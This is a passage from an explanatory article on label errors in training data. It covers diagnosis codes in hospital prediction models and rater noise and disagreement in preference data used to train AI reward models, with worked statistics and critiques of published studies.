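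A large neural network can also lower the corrected penalty by memorising individual patients. If the model gives a coded patient a risk of 90 percent, the corrected penalty is −0.46, and it keeps falling as the risk approaches 100 percent. In a simple model, raising the risk for coded patients also raises it for similar patients without the code, and their penalties rise in response. A network that can memorise patients can avoid this increase by raising the risk only for those with the code.

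Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which weights mistakes on coded patients by (1 + a − b) / 2 and mistakes on uncoded patients by (1 − a + b) / 2. With the rates from the earlier example, the weights are 0.59 and 0.41. The label errors in that example moved the cut-off for a true risk of 50 percent to 0.41, and the weighting moves it back. A developer who doesn't know the rates can try several weights and keep the one that works best on held-out data. But the method only corrects yes-or-no decisions at a true risk of 50 percent, so it doesn't help a hospital that acts at 10 percent.

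Both methods assume class-conditional noise. In the earlier example, two equally ill groups had learned risks of 10.8 and 7.8 percent because coders missed more cases in one of them. A developer who corrects both with the average miss rate of 25 percent gets 12.1 and 7.9 percent, which widens the gap from 3 points to 4. (Researchers have carried the same correction over to preference pairs, where it meets the same problem.)

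### When only the positive labels are reliable

Many diagnosis codes have few false positives but miss many cases. As *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* points out, hospitals have no billing code for the absence of a disease, so a patient without a code may still have the disease. *Positive-unlabelled learning* treats coded patients as known cases and uncoded patients as a mixture of cases and non-cases.

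When b is zero, the learned risk is the true risk multiplied by the code's sensitivity, so dividing by the sensitivity gives the true risk. *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, on a rare bone marrow cancer, adapts two standard methods for this kind of data. The Elkan-Noto method can estimate sensitivity as the model's average score among coded patients held out of training. If that average is 40 percent, the estimate is that coders record 40 percent of cases, so a score of 20 percent becomes a risk of 50 percent.

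This works if true cases are easy to recognise from the inputs. If they aren't, the developer will mistake a disease that is hard to predict for one that coders often miss. Suppose coders record 80 percent of cases, but the average true risk among those cases is only 50 percent, because many look healthy in the data. The average score is again 40 percent, and the developer will conclude that there are twice as many cases as there are.

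In the other method, the developer hides some known cases, the "spies", among the unlabelled patients and trains a model to separate the remaining known cases from everyone else. Unlabelled patients who score lower than nearly all the spies are probably non-cases, so the developer can use them as reliable negatives.

Most such methods also assume that the coded cases are a random sample of all cases. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* explains that this assumption often fails because patients with severe symptoms are more likely to get a diagnosis, and because stigma can stop both patients and clinicians from disclosing a problem.

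Vogel and Cordier (2025), in *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, tried to get around this by choosing inputs that coders don't use. They looked for uncoded sepsis in Swiss hospital data, using 63,434 coded cases and 250,000 other patients. Their inputs were mainly the costs of each stay, such as drugs, laboratory work and intensive care. They reasoned that hospitals treat the symptoms of sepsis even when nobody records the diagnosis, so an uncoded case should cost about as much as a coded one. But severe sepsis costs more to treat and is probably more likely to appear in the chart, so the coded cases may still be an expensive minority. They found that one of their models could identify uncoded cases effectively, and they call checking against outside evidence indispensable.

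*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a check can change an estimate. Of 1,329,120 US veterans, 1.85 percent had a code for self-harm. The researchers estimated the true share at 10.46 percent using PULSNAR, a method that sorts the coded cases into subtypes and estimates the number of hidden cases for each, because coders may record some kinds of self-harm more often than others. Reviewers then read the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one from each percentage point of predicted probability between 1 and 97. The predictions implied about 48 cases, and the reviewers found 39. Adjusting for this difference lowered the estimate to 7.91 percent, which means that codes captured about 23 percent of the self-harm documented in the records.

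The sample was spread evenly over the predicted probabilities, but most veterans had low ones. Their average was 8.8 percent, so at least half of them must have scored below 18 percent, a range that supplied only about 17 of the 97 charts. A few more or fewer cases among those 17 could change the estimated total considerably. A random sample within each range, with more charts from the ranges that held more veterans, would have given a more reliable estimate.

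### When nobody knows the error rates

*Confident learning* looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method and released it as a software package called Cleanlab. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, four in their experiments. Train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels in that part, then repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
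2. For each class, calculate the average probability that the model gives to that class among the cases recorded in it. This is the threshold for the class.
3. For each case, find the classes whose probability reaches the threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the case.
4. Scale up the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, then remove the suspects or send them to a reviewer.

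Suppose coded patients average a predicted risk of 60 percent, and uncoded patients average a 95 percent predicted chance of being healthy. The method flags an uncoded patient with a risk of 70 percent as a missed case, and a coded patient with a risk of 3 percent as a false code. It leaves alone a coded patient with a risk of 30 percent, because neither that risk nor the 70 percent chance of being healthy reaches the threshold for its class.

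Separate thresholds help when one class is rare or the model is overconfident about another. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method identifies all the mislabeled examples and no others under certain conditions, including class-conditional noise and predictions that stay within a set distance of their ideal values. Ideal predictions depend only on the true class. Such predictions are plausible for clear photographs, which a good model can classify with near certainty, but much less so for strokes, because a patient's age and blood pressure seldom determine whether they will have one.

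In a group of 1,000 patients with a true risk of 4 percent, 40 fall ill and correctly receive the code. The model gives each of them a 96 percent chance of being healthy, which is above the threshold, so the method flags all 40 correct labels as wrong. If the developer deletes those labels, the next model will learn that such patients never fall ill.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) applies the same idea through training penalties that reduce or remove the influence of cases whose recorded label the model gives a low probability, on the grounds that such labels are likely to be wrong. These penalties made it easier to find errors the researchers had added to standard image collections. In hospital records, they could also remove heart attacks with unusual symptoms, which doctors already tend to miss.

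*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* shows that a flag can be much more reliable for one label than for another. Experts re-examined retinal photographs on which a model and the human graders disagreed about diabetic eye disease. Of 880 photographs the graders had marked as diseased, 64 percent were mislabeled, compared with 5 percent of 2,710 marked as healthy. Letting the model overrule the graders on the second group would have fixed 140 labels but replaced 2,570 correct ones with wrong ones.

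Confident learning can also miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a human review of 40,000 scanned pages, which found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 percent. The method estimated 2 to 6 percent, depending on the model, and with its default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) notes that the problem is worst when label noise has already damaged the model. For example, if coders miss 40 percent of cases at one clinic, the model learns to predict fewer cases there, and the missing codes don't stand out as errors.

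Some alternatives need less computing or are more reliable, at least in experiments. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no single method was best in every test. The most dependable one averaged the model's probabilities throughout training and measured how far the average for the most likely other class exceeded that for the recorded class. The average includes the early stage, before a network has memorised wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), an audit of one finished image model took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, while confident learning needed four more models and about 23 minutes of computing. The audit also separated right from wrong labels better in every run where some classes had higher error rates than others.

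### Combining many cheap labels with a few hundred good ones

A few hundred checked charts are too few to train most models from scratch, but they are enough to correct a model trained on the recorded labels. Under class-conditional noise, that model already ranks patients correctly, and only its probabilities are wrong. The developer can use the charts to estimate the straight line that converts the model's predicted risks into true ones, with a separate line for each clinic or group if there are enough charts. The same charts can't also be used to test the corrected model.

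*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method introduced in 2023, avoids assumptions about how the errors arise. It needs cheap labels for everyone and good labels for a random sample:

estimate = average cheap label for everyone + average of (good label − cheap label) in the sample

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its 10,000 patients have heart failure. A language model reads every chart and marks 15 percent. Clinicians then read 400 random charts, 56 of which the model had marked. They reject 14 of those and find 6 cases the model missed, so they count 48. The model's count in the sample is too high by 8 out of 400, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting that from 15 percent gives a corrected estimate of 13 percent.

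The 400 charts alone would have given an estimate of 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8.8 to 15.2 percent. The combined estimate has an interval of about 10.7 to 15.3 percent. The clinicians would have had to read nearly twice as many charts to get an interval that narrow from charts alone.

The gain depends on how often the two labels disagree. Here they disagreed on 20 of 400 charts. If they had disagreed on 100, with the same net error, the combined interval would have been wider than the one from the charts alone. A refinement of the method gives the flawed labels less weight when they often disagree with the checked ones.

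A developer can train a model in the same way by averaging penalties instead of labels. The model then minimizes the average penalty on the flawed labels for everyone, plus the average change in penalty when the checked labels replace the flawed ones in the sample. Unlike the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, this method needs no error rates, and it is right on average even if coders miss more cases at one clinic than another. With 400 charts, it suits a logistic regression with a handful of inputs, but the second term is too noisy for a model with thousands of parameters.

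### Language models as chart reviewers

A language model can apply a written definition to every chart in a database, which no team of nurses could do. It can also look for evidence of a disease that the chart never names, as the German physicians did for sepsis. It can therefore supply labels cheaply, but researchers have to measure its accuracy for each condition and hospital, as they do with codes. A model that reliably finds "diabetes" in a discharge summary may do badly with "probable TIA".

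A second or third language model can't reliably replace the human check, because models trained on similar text and given the same instructions are likely to share many of their mistakes. If three models each miss 10 percent of cases independently, a majority vote misses only 2.8 percent. But if all three miss the same cases, for instance those whose charts describe the symptoms without naming the disease, the vote still misses 10 percent. The models will agree on almost every chart in both situations, so a developer can't tell from their agreement which one applies.

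For the same reason, clinicians shouldn't check only the charts on which the models disagree, because that sample leaves out every error the models share. They should read a random sample that includes charts on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answers. Where possible, they should also use evidence beyond the note, such as laboratory results, because a language model and a clinician will both miss what the note leaves out.

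### How the training methods perform on medical data

Researchers developed most noise-robust training methods on photographs. In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on predicting COVID-19 from tables of blood results and vital signs recorded in English emergency departments. The training set had 22,737 visits, 1,182 of them positive. Before training, they changed 10 to 40 percent of the positive labels to negative and 0.5 percent of the negative labels to positive.

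*Label smoothing* replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less certain values, such as 0.9 and 0.1. *Mix-up* trains the model on blends of two patients, averaging both their results and their labels. *Neighbour consistency* penalises the model for making different predictions for patients with similar internal representations, whatever their labels.

Label smoothing did worst of the three. The other two helped mainly when more than 10 percent of positive labels were wrong. On patients from the same hospital, neighbour consistency lowered the AUC from 0.890 with ordinary training to 0.885 at 10 percent noise, but raised it from 0.856 to 0.884 at 40 percent. At 40 percent noise, both methods caught 87 percent of COVID-19 cases, but neighbour consistency raised specificity from 55 to 64 percent, which would spare many patients a false positive.

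Without any remedy, the AUC fell only from 0.884 to 0.856 when 40 percent of positive labels were wrong. This fits the theory of class-conditional noise, so the experiment tested the methods on the least harmful kind of error.

*Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (Li, Luo and Aickelin, 2025) presents a method for measurements that change over time. Within each class, the method sorts cases by their penalty. It uses labels with small penalties as given, blends those in the middle with the model's own predictions, and leaves out labels with large penalties. The researchers tested it on two collections of hospital records and 13 general benchmarks, and averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

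With 10 percent of labels changed at random, the new method scored 0.831 and the best earlier method 0.829. With 50 percent changed, they scored 0.681 and 0.644, while ordinary training scored 0.482. The new method also led, by 0.737 to 0.690, when 40 percent of labels were wrong and the errors depended on the features of the case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low noise and rare classes, both common in health records, are still unsolved problems. On one of the hospital collections, some rival methods gave every patient the same prediction and still scored 0.86, so an average over 15 datasets is a poor measure of how well a method works for patients in the rare classes, who matter most.

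In both studies, the researchers created the errors themselves. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on both artificial errors and real ones made by people or software. The table shows ordinary training and two of the ten methods. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-penalty cases for the other to learn from. Symmetric cross-entropy changes the penalty to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. The figures are test-set accuracy when the developer uses noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, as would usually happen in practice.

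| Images | Source of the errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, classes of similar size | Artificial, 50% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Skin lesions, some classes rare | Artificial, 20% | 80.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Retinas (DRTiD) | Community health workers | 59.4% | 36.9% | 55.1% |
| Retinas (Kaggle DR+) | Original graders | 67.2% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
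| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Software reading radiologists' reports | 34.3% | 35.8% | 38.2% |

The artificial errors in the table depended on the image, which made them harder to handle than random ones, but both methods still gained about 14 points on the bowel tissue images. Ordinary training outperformed all ten methods on the first set of retinal images. On the second set, two of the ten outperformed ordinary training, by less than half a point. Six of the ten outperformed it on the chest X-rays, though the gains were often small enough to be due to chance.

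Much of the failure comes from rare classes. On the skin lesions, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two uncommon classes early in training, because the network made large errors on them, and the network then never identified either class. Ma and colleagues loosened another method's threshold for rare classes and made other changes to it. The method's accuracy on the first set of retinas rose from 44.3 to 58.2 percent, still slightly below that of ordinary training.

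These methods are therefore likely to help when many labels are wrong, the errors are scattered and the classes are similar in size. Hospital codes often meet none of these conditions, and even removing the errors may barely help, as *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* found in Dublin. Every comparison should include ordinary training and results for each class and group.

### Accurate records of the wrong quantity

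None of these methods would have fixed the risk score that predicted cost instead of need. The bills were accurate, so a and b would have been close to zero, and the corrected penalty would have been almost the same as the ordinary one. Confident learning would not have flagged a very ill Black patient with low costs, because the model also predicted low costs. If reviewers had checked 400 patients' recorded costs against their invoices, prediction-powered inference would have returned almost the same average cost.

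The 400 reviews could have helped if the reviewers had recorded something closer to need, such as each patient's active conditions and blood pressure. The developer could then have estimated how far cost understated need in each group. But someone would first have had to identify need as what the hospital wanted to know, and tell the reviewers to measure it.

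## Measuring error and disagreement in preference data

Preference labels are harder to check than diagnosis codes. A hospital can pay someone to reread the charts behind its codes, but a preference record leaves out the rater's reasons, and many prompts have no right answer to compare the label against.

The equivalent of chart review depends on the prompt. If the user asked who the president of South Africa is, a fact-checker with a search engine can check which answer is right. If the user asked for a poem about South Africa, the rater is the best source on their own preference, much as patients were the best source on their own knee pain. In that case, the developer can only ask the rater again or ask other people.

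A choice that looks wrong can have several causes. The rater may have meant to pick the answer naming Ramaphosa as South Africa's president but clicked on the other one. Or the rater may not know who the president is and may have picked the answer that sounded more certain. If both answers name Ramaphosa, the same rater might prefer the shorter one on Monday and the longer one on Friday. If the user asked whether the president is doing a good job, some raters will want a verdict and others a neutral summary, and they will still disagree if asked again next week.

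| Cause | If the same rater judges the pair again | If an expert checks the facts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually a different choice | Error found | More ratings |
| Rater cannot judge the answer | Often the same choice | Error found | Better tools or a better-informed rater |
| Unstable preference | Perhaps a different choice | No error | Treat the pair as a close call |
| Difference of values | The same choice | No error | Decide whose preference counts |

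### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between two raters is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose each rater independently prefers answer A with 75 percent probability. Both choose A 56.25 percent of the time and both choose B 6.25 percent, so they agree on only 62.5 percent of pairs, even though neither has made a mistake.

Other situations produce the same figure. If A is correct and each rater has an independent 25 percent chance of getting it wrong, two raters again agree 62.5 percent of the time. The figure is also the same if three quarters of the population firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A developer who sees 62.5 percent can't tell from that figure alone whether the choice is a matter of taste, a quarter of the labels are wrong, or two groups have a settled disagreement.

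Comparing raters with an expert runs into the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modelled a rater who judges a share c of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If a careful rater prefers A with probability p and the expert prefers A with probability q, then

agreement = 1/2 + 2 × c × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 75 percent, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 62.5 percent of the time, and a rater who flips a coin for a fifth of the pairs agrees 60 percent of the time. The expert would have to label about 4,000 pairs to tell these two raters apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

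Real datasets also contain pairs with an obvious winner, which make the task easier. The researchers calculated how few pairs the best possible audit would need if the auditor knew exactly how likely a careful rater was to choose each answer. On three public datasets, it would still need between 100 and 500 pairs per rater. On a fourth, where most choices were clear, it would need far fewer. A rater might label 1,000 pairs a week, so a developer who can afford such an audit every week could almost afford to have the experts do the labelling.

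### Asking the same rater twice

The alternative that *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends is to slip some pairs into a rater's work twice and count how often the two choices match. Differences between people then drop out. Let d be the share of carefully judged pairs on which the rater's second choice is effectively random. Then

agreement with oneself = 1/2 + c × (1 − d) / 2

A careful rater with perfectly stable preferences gives the same answer to every repeated pair, while one who flips a coin for a fifth of the pairs repeats their answer 90 percent of the time on average. With thirty repeated pairs, the second rater has about a 96 percent chance of at least one mismatch.

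The test has two gaps. A careful rater with unstable preferences on a fifth of the pairs also scores 90 percent, because the formula contains only the product of c and 1 − d. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or who firmly believes that Zuma is still president, scores 100 percent.

The method works best if careful people seldom change their minds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often do, and that many recorded choices do not reflect genuine preferences. The paper draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

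The researchers looked for cases in which one person had scored two similar items on a 100-point scale, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Software rated the similarity of the prompts, with 1 meaning identical. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, the threshold for "similar" was 0.9. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.7. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36 percent).

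These scores should not necessarily have been equal, because different answers can deserve different scores. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. A check in the article's appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs at the same threshold. Those pairs were probably matched by prompt alone, so they include scores that one person gave to different models' answers to the same question.

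The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

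Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. But they judged from the content and assumed that nobody could hold a preference about a greeting, so their finding that every inconsistent score on a greeting was a non-attitude is nearly true by definition. A rater who scores several answers side by side may also score the same greeting higher next to a poor answer than next to a good one. Because the 44 cases include only scores that differed, they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

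The PluriHarms result rests on seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat, so a careful rater should score the two prompts differently. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings, the rater had done this, scoring the prompt the researchers judged more harmful over 15 points higher.

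On the three equivalent pairs, 17 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both questions asked how to find security flaws in an app. Individuals' scores often differed widely, but the averages were almost the same, 48 and 49, so the differences would cancel out over many raters. In another pair, both requests asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the average scores were 80 and 65. Adding raters would not remove that gap. It comes from the wording, unless the raters correctly saw a difference that the researchers missed.

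Removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, because the more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average. But the measure of consistency was how much a person's scores varied among different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, after allowing for that person's general use of the scale. Someone who carefully distinguishes harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones would also give widely varying scores, and might be among the first removed.

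A developer can learn more by combining both kinds of repetition. Suppose several raters each judge the same 200 pairs twice. If a rater's two choices match 90 percent of the time, but two different raters' choices match only 70 percent of the time, most of the disagreement between raters is stable. It comes from differences in what they value, what they know or how they read the instructions. Fact-checking the pairs that have a right answer would show how much of it comes from differences in knowledge.

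### Why a share flagged by software is not an error rate

Software can screen a whole dataset for a tiny fraction of the cost of repeated ratings. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, the confident learning package described earlier, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
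| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The article calls these figures estimated noise ratios, but they depend on how predictable the labels are, because the software flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one. If a model could not predict the labels at all, its predictions would hover around 50 percent, and so would the thresholds for both classes. The software would then flag about half of the items even if every label were right. The figure for SHP is close to that, so it does not show that nearly half of the dataset's labels are wrong.

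The form of the labels may explain much of the difference between datasets. In HelpSteer, each answer has its own helpfulness score from 0 to 4, and the researchers labelled answers above the median as good and the rest as bad. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, contains choices between two answers. It has about 161,000 training pairs, and the table lists almost exactly twice as many items, so the researchers appear to have split each pair and labelled one answer good and the other bad. If a rater saw two good answers and chose the slightly better one, the other would count as bad, and the software may well flag that label as an error even though the rater did nothing wrong.

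A low share of flags does not show that the labels are accurate either. The scores in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 consistently overrates long answers, a model trained on the data can learn to predict the inflated scores, and the software will not flag them. To estimate an error rate from the flags, someone has to review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged items, as with diagnosis codes.

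### Evidence from changing the labels

Another approach is to change how the labels are made and see whether the results improve. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the human choices in HH-RLHF and found that it disagreed with the rater on 25 percent of the pairs. They flipped those labels, then trained one language model on the original data and another on the altered data.

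An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each model's answers to 4,000 test prompts with those of their shared starting model. The model trained on the original labels won 51.0 percent of the time, and the one trained on flipped labels won 55.7 percent. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, flipping 20 percent of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4 to 60.2 percent, a difference that could be chance.

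Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping 25 percent of the labels corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is plausible, but it does not mean that 25 percent of the labels were wrong. If 60 percent of the flipped labels had been wrong, flipping would have corrected 15 percent of the dataset's labels and spoiled another 10 percent.

The gain might also have little to do with errors. Flipping replaces unusual choices with the ones a typical rater would have made. If the AI judge favors the same responses as a typical rater, it will rate a model trained on the more uniform data higher, even if the unusual choices were sincere. Having people reread a few hundred flipped pairs, without knowing which label was the original, would have been a more direct test.

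Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, come closer to a chart review because they varied the information and tools available to human annotators. In the simplest version, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the next, they also saw a language model's notes on the kind of task, how objective or controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. In the most thorough version, annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims and a language model to run code. They could also consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

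The researchers trained a reward model on the results of each method and averaged its scores on standard tests. The starting model scored 71.0. Plain human annotation raised this by 0.4 points, annotation with notes by 1.1 and the full checking procedure by 3.2. Each method covered a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before the methods were applied had differed by up to 0.6 points. That difference may account for the 0.4-point gain, but it is too small to explain the 3.2-point gain.

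It suggests that many of the mistakes came from annotators who could not judge the answers without help. Several of the tests measure factual or mathematical correctness, where a search engine or a program should help most, so the benefit may be smaller for questions of taste. A rise in test scores shows that the labels improved, but not how many had been wrong.

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters asked to choose the more "helpful" answer. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, so repeated ratings by the same person can't reveal the misunderstanding.

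Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement among annotators. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three annotators judge answers to questions about images. After pilot rounds, they told annotators to count serious omissions as errors and to ignore minor or ambiguous points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The share of answers on which all three agreed about correctness rose from 61 to 75 percent. For comparisons of two answers, the paper's measure of agreement rose from 63 to 75 percent.

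If all the disagreement about correctness had come from independent mistakes, this increase in agreement would mean that each annotator's accuracy had risen from about 85 to 91 percent. But annotators told to ignore ambiguous points will agree more even if their judgment is no better than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the developer wanted to know about the ambiguous points.

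### More raters, human and artificial

When a pair has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, the majority vote of a few raters is noticeably more accurate than a single rating. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right on 51.2 percent of pairs and exactly two are right on another 38.4 percent, so the majority is right on about 90 percent. With five such raters, the majority is right on about 94 percent.

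Adding raters does not remove a bias they share. Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the wrong answer is so well written that each rater has only a 20 percent chance of choosing the right one. On these pairs, a majority of three is right only about 10 percent of the time, so it does worse than a single rater. Overall accuracy still rises from 74 to 82 percent, because voting improves accuracy on the other 900. With a very large number of raters, overall accuracy approaches 90 percent, and almost every remaining error is a wrong answer that persuaded most raters. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to score such answers highly, because the votes favor them so consistently.

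AI raters make it affordable to collect large numbers of votes. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with three PhD students on 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. The students agreed with one another on 77 to 80 percent of pairs, and the models agreed with one another on 90 to 96 percent. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74 to 90 percent. The researchers conclude that the models' choices reliably reflect human preferences.

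Average agreement was about 78 percent between students, 83 percent between students and models, and 93 percent between models. If every comparison had a better answer, each student found it 88 percent of the time and each model 94 percent, and all their mistakes were independent, the three figures would be 79, 83 and 89 percent. The models therefore agreed with one another somewhat more than independent mistakes at these rates would produce.

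The models may share a taste that the students lack, such as a preference for thorough answers. An explanation more favourable to the models is that some pairs were nearly equal in quality, and the students split on these while the models all chose the answer that most people would prefer. The students were also allowed to declare ties, which would lower their agreement with everyone. A sample of 300 pairs and three students is too small to show which explanation is right, and adding a seventh model would not help.

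A developer can test directly for a bias that AI raters share. To test for a preference for length, for example, the developer can take pairs of equally good answers, pad one answer in each pair with repetition, and count how often the raters choose the padded one. If all six raters choose it 70 percent of the time, part of their agreement comes from making the same mistake. To catch biases that nobody has thought of, people need to check a random sample of the ratings, as with language models that read charts.

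### Faults that raters cannot see

Even careful people may miss a hidden fault in an answer, and such faults can be common. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering questions from college exams and mathematics tests. They selected responses with correct final answers and paid experts in each subject to read the reasoning. The experts found flaws in 40 percent of these responses.

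A rater who compared only the final answer with the answer key would have accepted all of these responses. The 40 percent figure does not apply to chatbot answers in general, because the researchers left out the easiest questions, which a model got right in all ten attempts, and the models date from 2024. But few chatbot raters are specialists in the subject of every question they see.

Agreement between raters cannot reveal faults that both miss, just as it could not reveal the omissions in medical charts. When an answer cites a court case that does not exist, two raters without a legal database may agree that it is well supported. They will make the same choice if asked again, and every measure of consistency will be high.

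A developer can estimate how often raters miss such faults by planting some. Suppose the developer adds one false statement to a copy of each of 200 sound answers and asks raters to choose between the two versions. If they choose the sound version 130 times, they probably noticed the fault in about 60 pairs and guessed on the other 140, getting half of those right. Their sensitivity to this kind of fault is therefore about 30 percent. Repeating the test with a search engine or a specialist would show how much each improves detection.

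Developers can plant only the faults they can think of, and these may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a model that has learned to sound convincing. For some answers, better evidence comes only later, as it does for patients whom nobody tested. A program that looked correct to every rater may crash when people use it, and a developer who records such failures can count how many of the raters' choices they contradict.

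## Training reward models on noisy preferences

Developers have to train reward models on raters' choices even when they know some of those choices are wrong. As with diagnosis codes, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number, and errors related to the content of the answers do the most harm.

### What random flips do to reward gaps

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of raters who prefer an answer into a reward gap. If a share p prefers A to B, a reward model that fits the data well learns

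r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. A preference of 90 percent gives a gap of 2.20.

Suppose that every choice has the same chance, e, of ending up reversed in the data. A then appears as the winner if the rater chose A and the choice survived, or if the rater chose B and the choice flipped:

recorded share for A = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

This is the formula for the learned risk, with both error rates equal to e. If e is 20 percent, a 90 percent preference appears as 74 percent, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

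| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer keeps the higher score in every row, and would at any flip rate below 50 percent. But the score gap shrinks most for strong preferences and cannot exceed 1.39, the value for a recorded preference of 80 percent. The reward model's scores therefore barely distinguish a clear improvement from an overwhelming one.

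Preference pairs often need only one error rate, whereas diagnosis codes needed two, one for missed cases and one for false codes. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if raters err more often in favour of one position, such as the left, the effect on training is the same as that of a single average flip rate. This is because swapping the two answers turns a left win into a right win and only changes the sign of the reward gap.

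This doesn't cover every rater whose errors favour one side. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80 percent of pairs, this annotator mislabels the other 20 percent, which includes every pair the older model should have won. A reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style will learn to score its answers higher every time.

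### How errors tied to content reverse the order

Length can have the same effect. Suppose careful raters would prefer a short answer to a long one 60 percent of the time, but the actual raters pick the long answer in 30 percent of the cases where they should pick the short one, and the short answer in 5 percent of the cases where they should pick the long one. The recorded share for the short answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44 percent, so the reward model scores the long answer higher.

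The overall error rate in this example is also 20 percent. If these errors had been spread evenly, the short answer would have kept its lead, with a recorded share of 56 percent. With the uneven errors, a short answer needs a true preference above 69 percent to lead in the recorded preferences.

Errors can even reverse the order of two answers without changing the majority choice in any comparison. Suppose raters compared answers A and C with a third answer, B, but never with each other. The true preference is 90 percent for A over B and 75 percent for C over B, so A is the best of the three. But A is long and technical, and 40 percent of the choices between A and B are flipped, while none of those between C and B are. A's recorded share against B falls to 58 percent, a reward gap of 0.32, while C's gap stays at 1.10. The reward model therefore ranks C above A.

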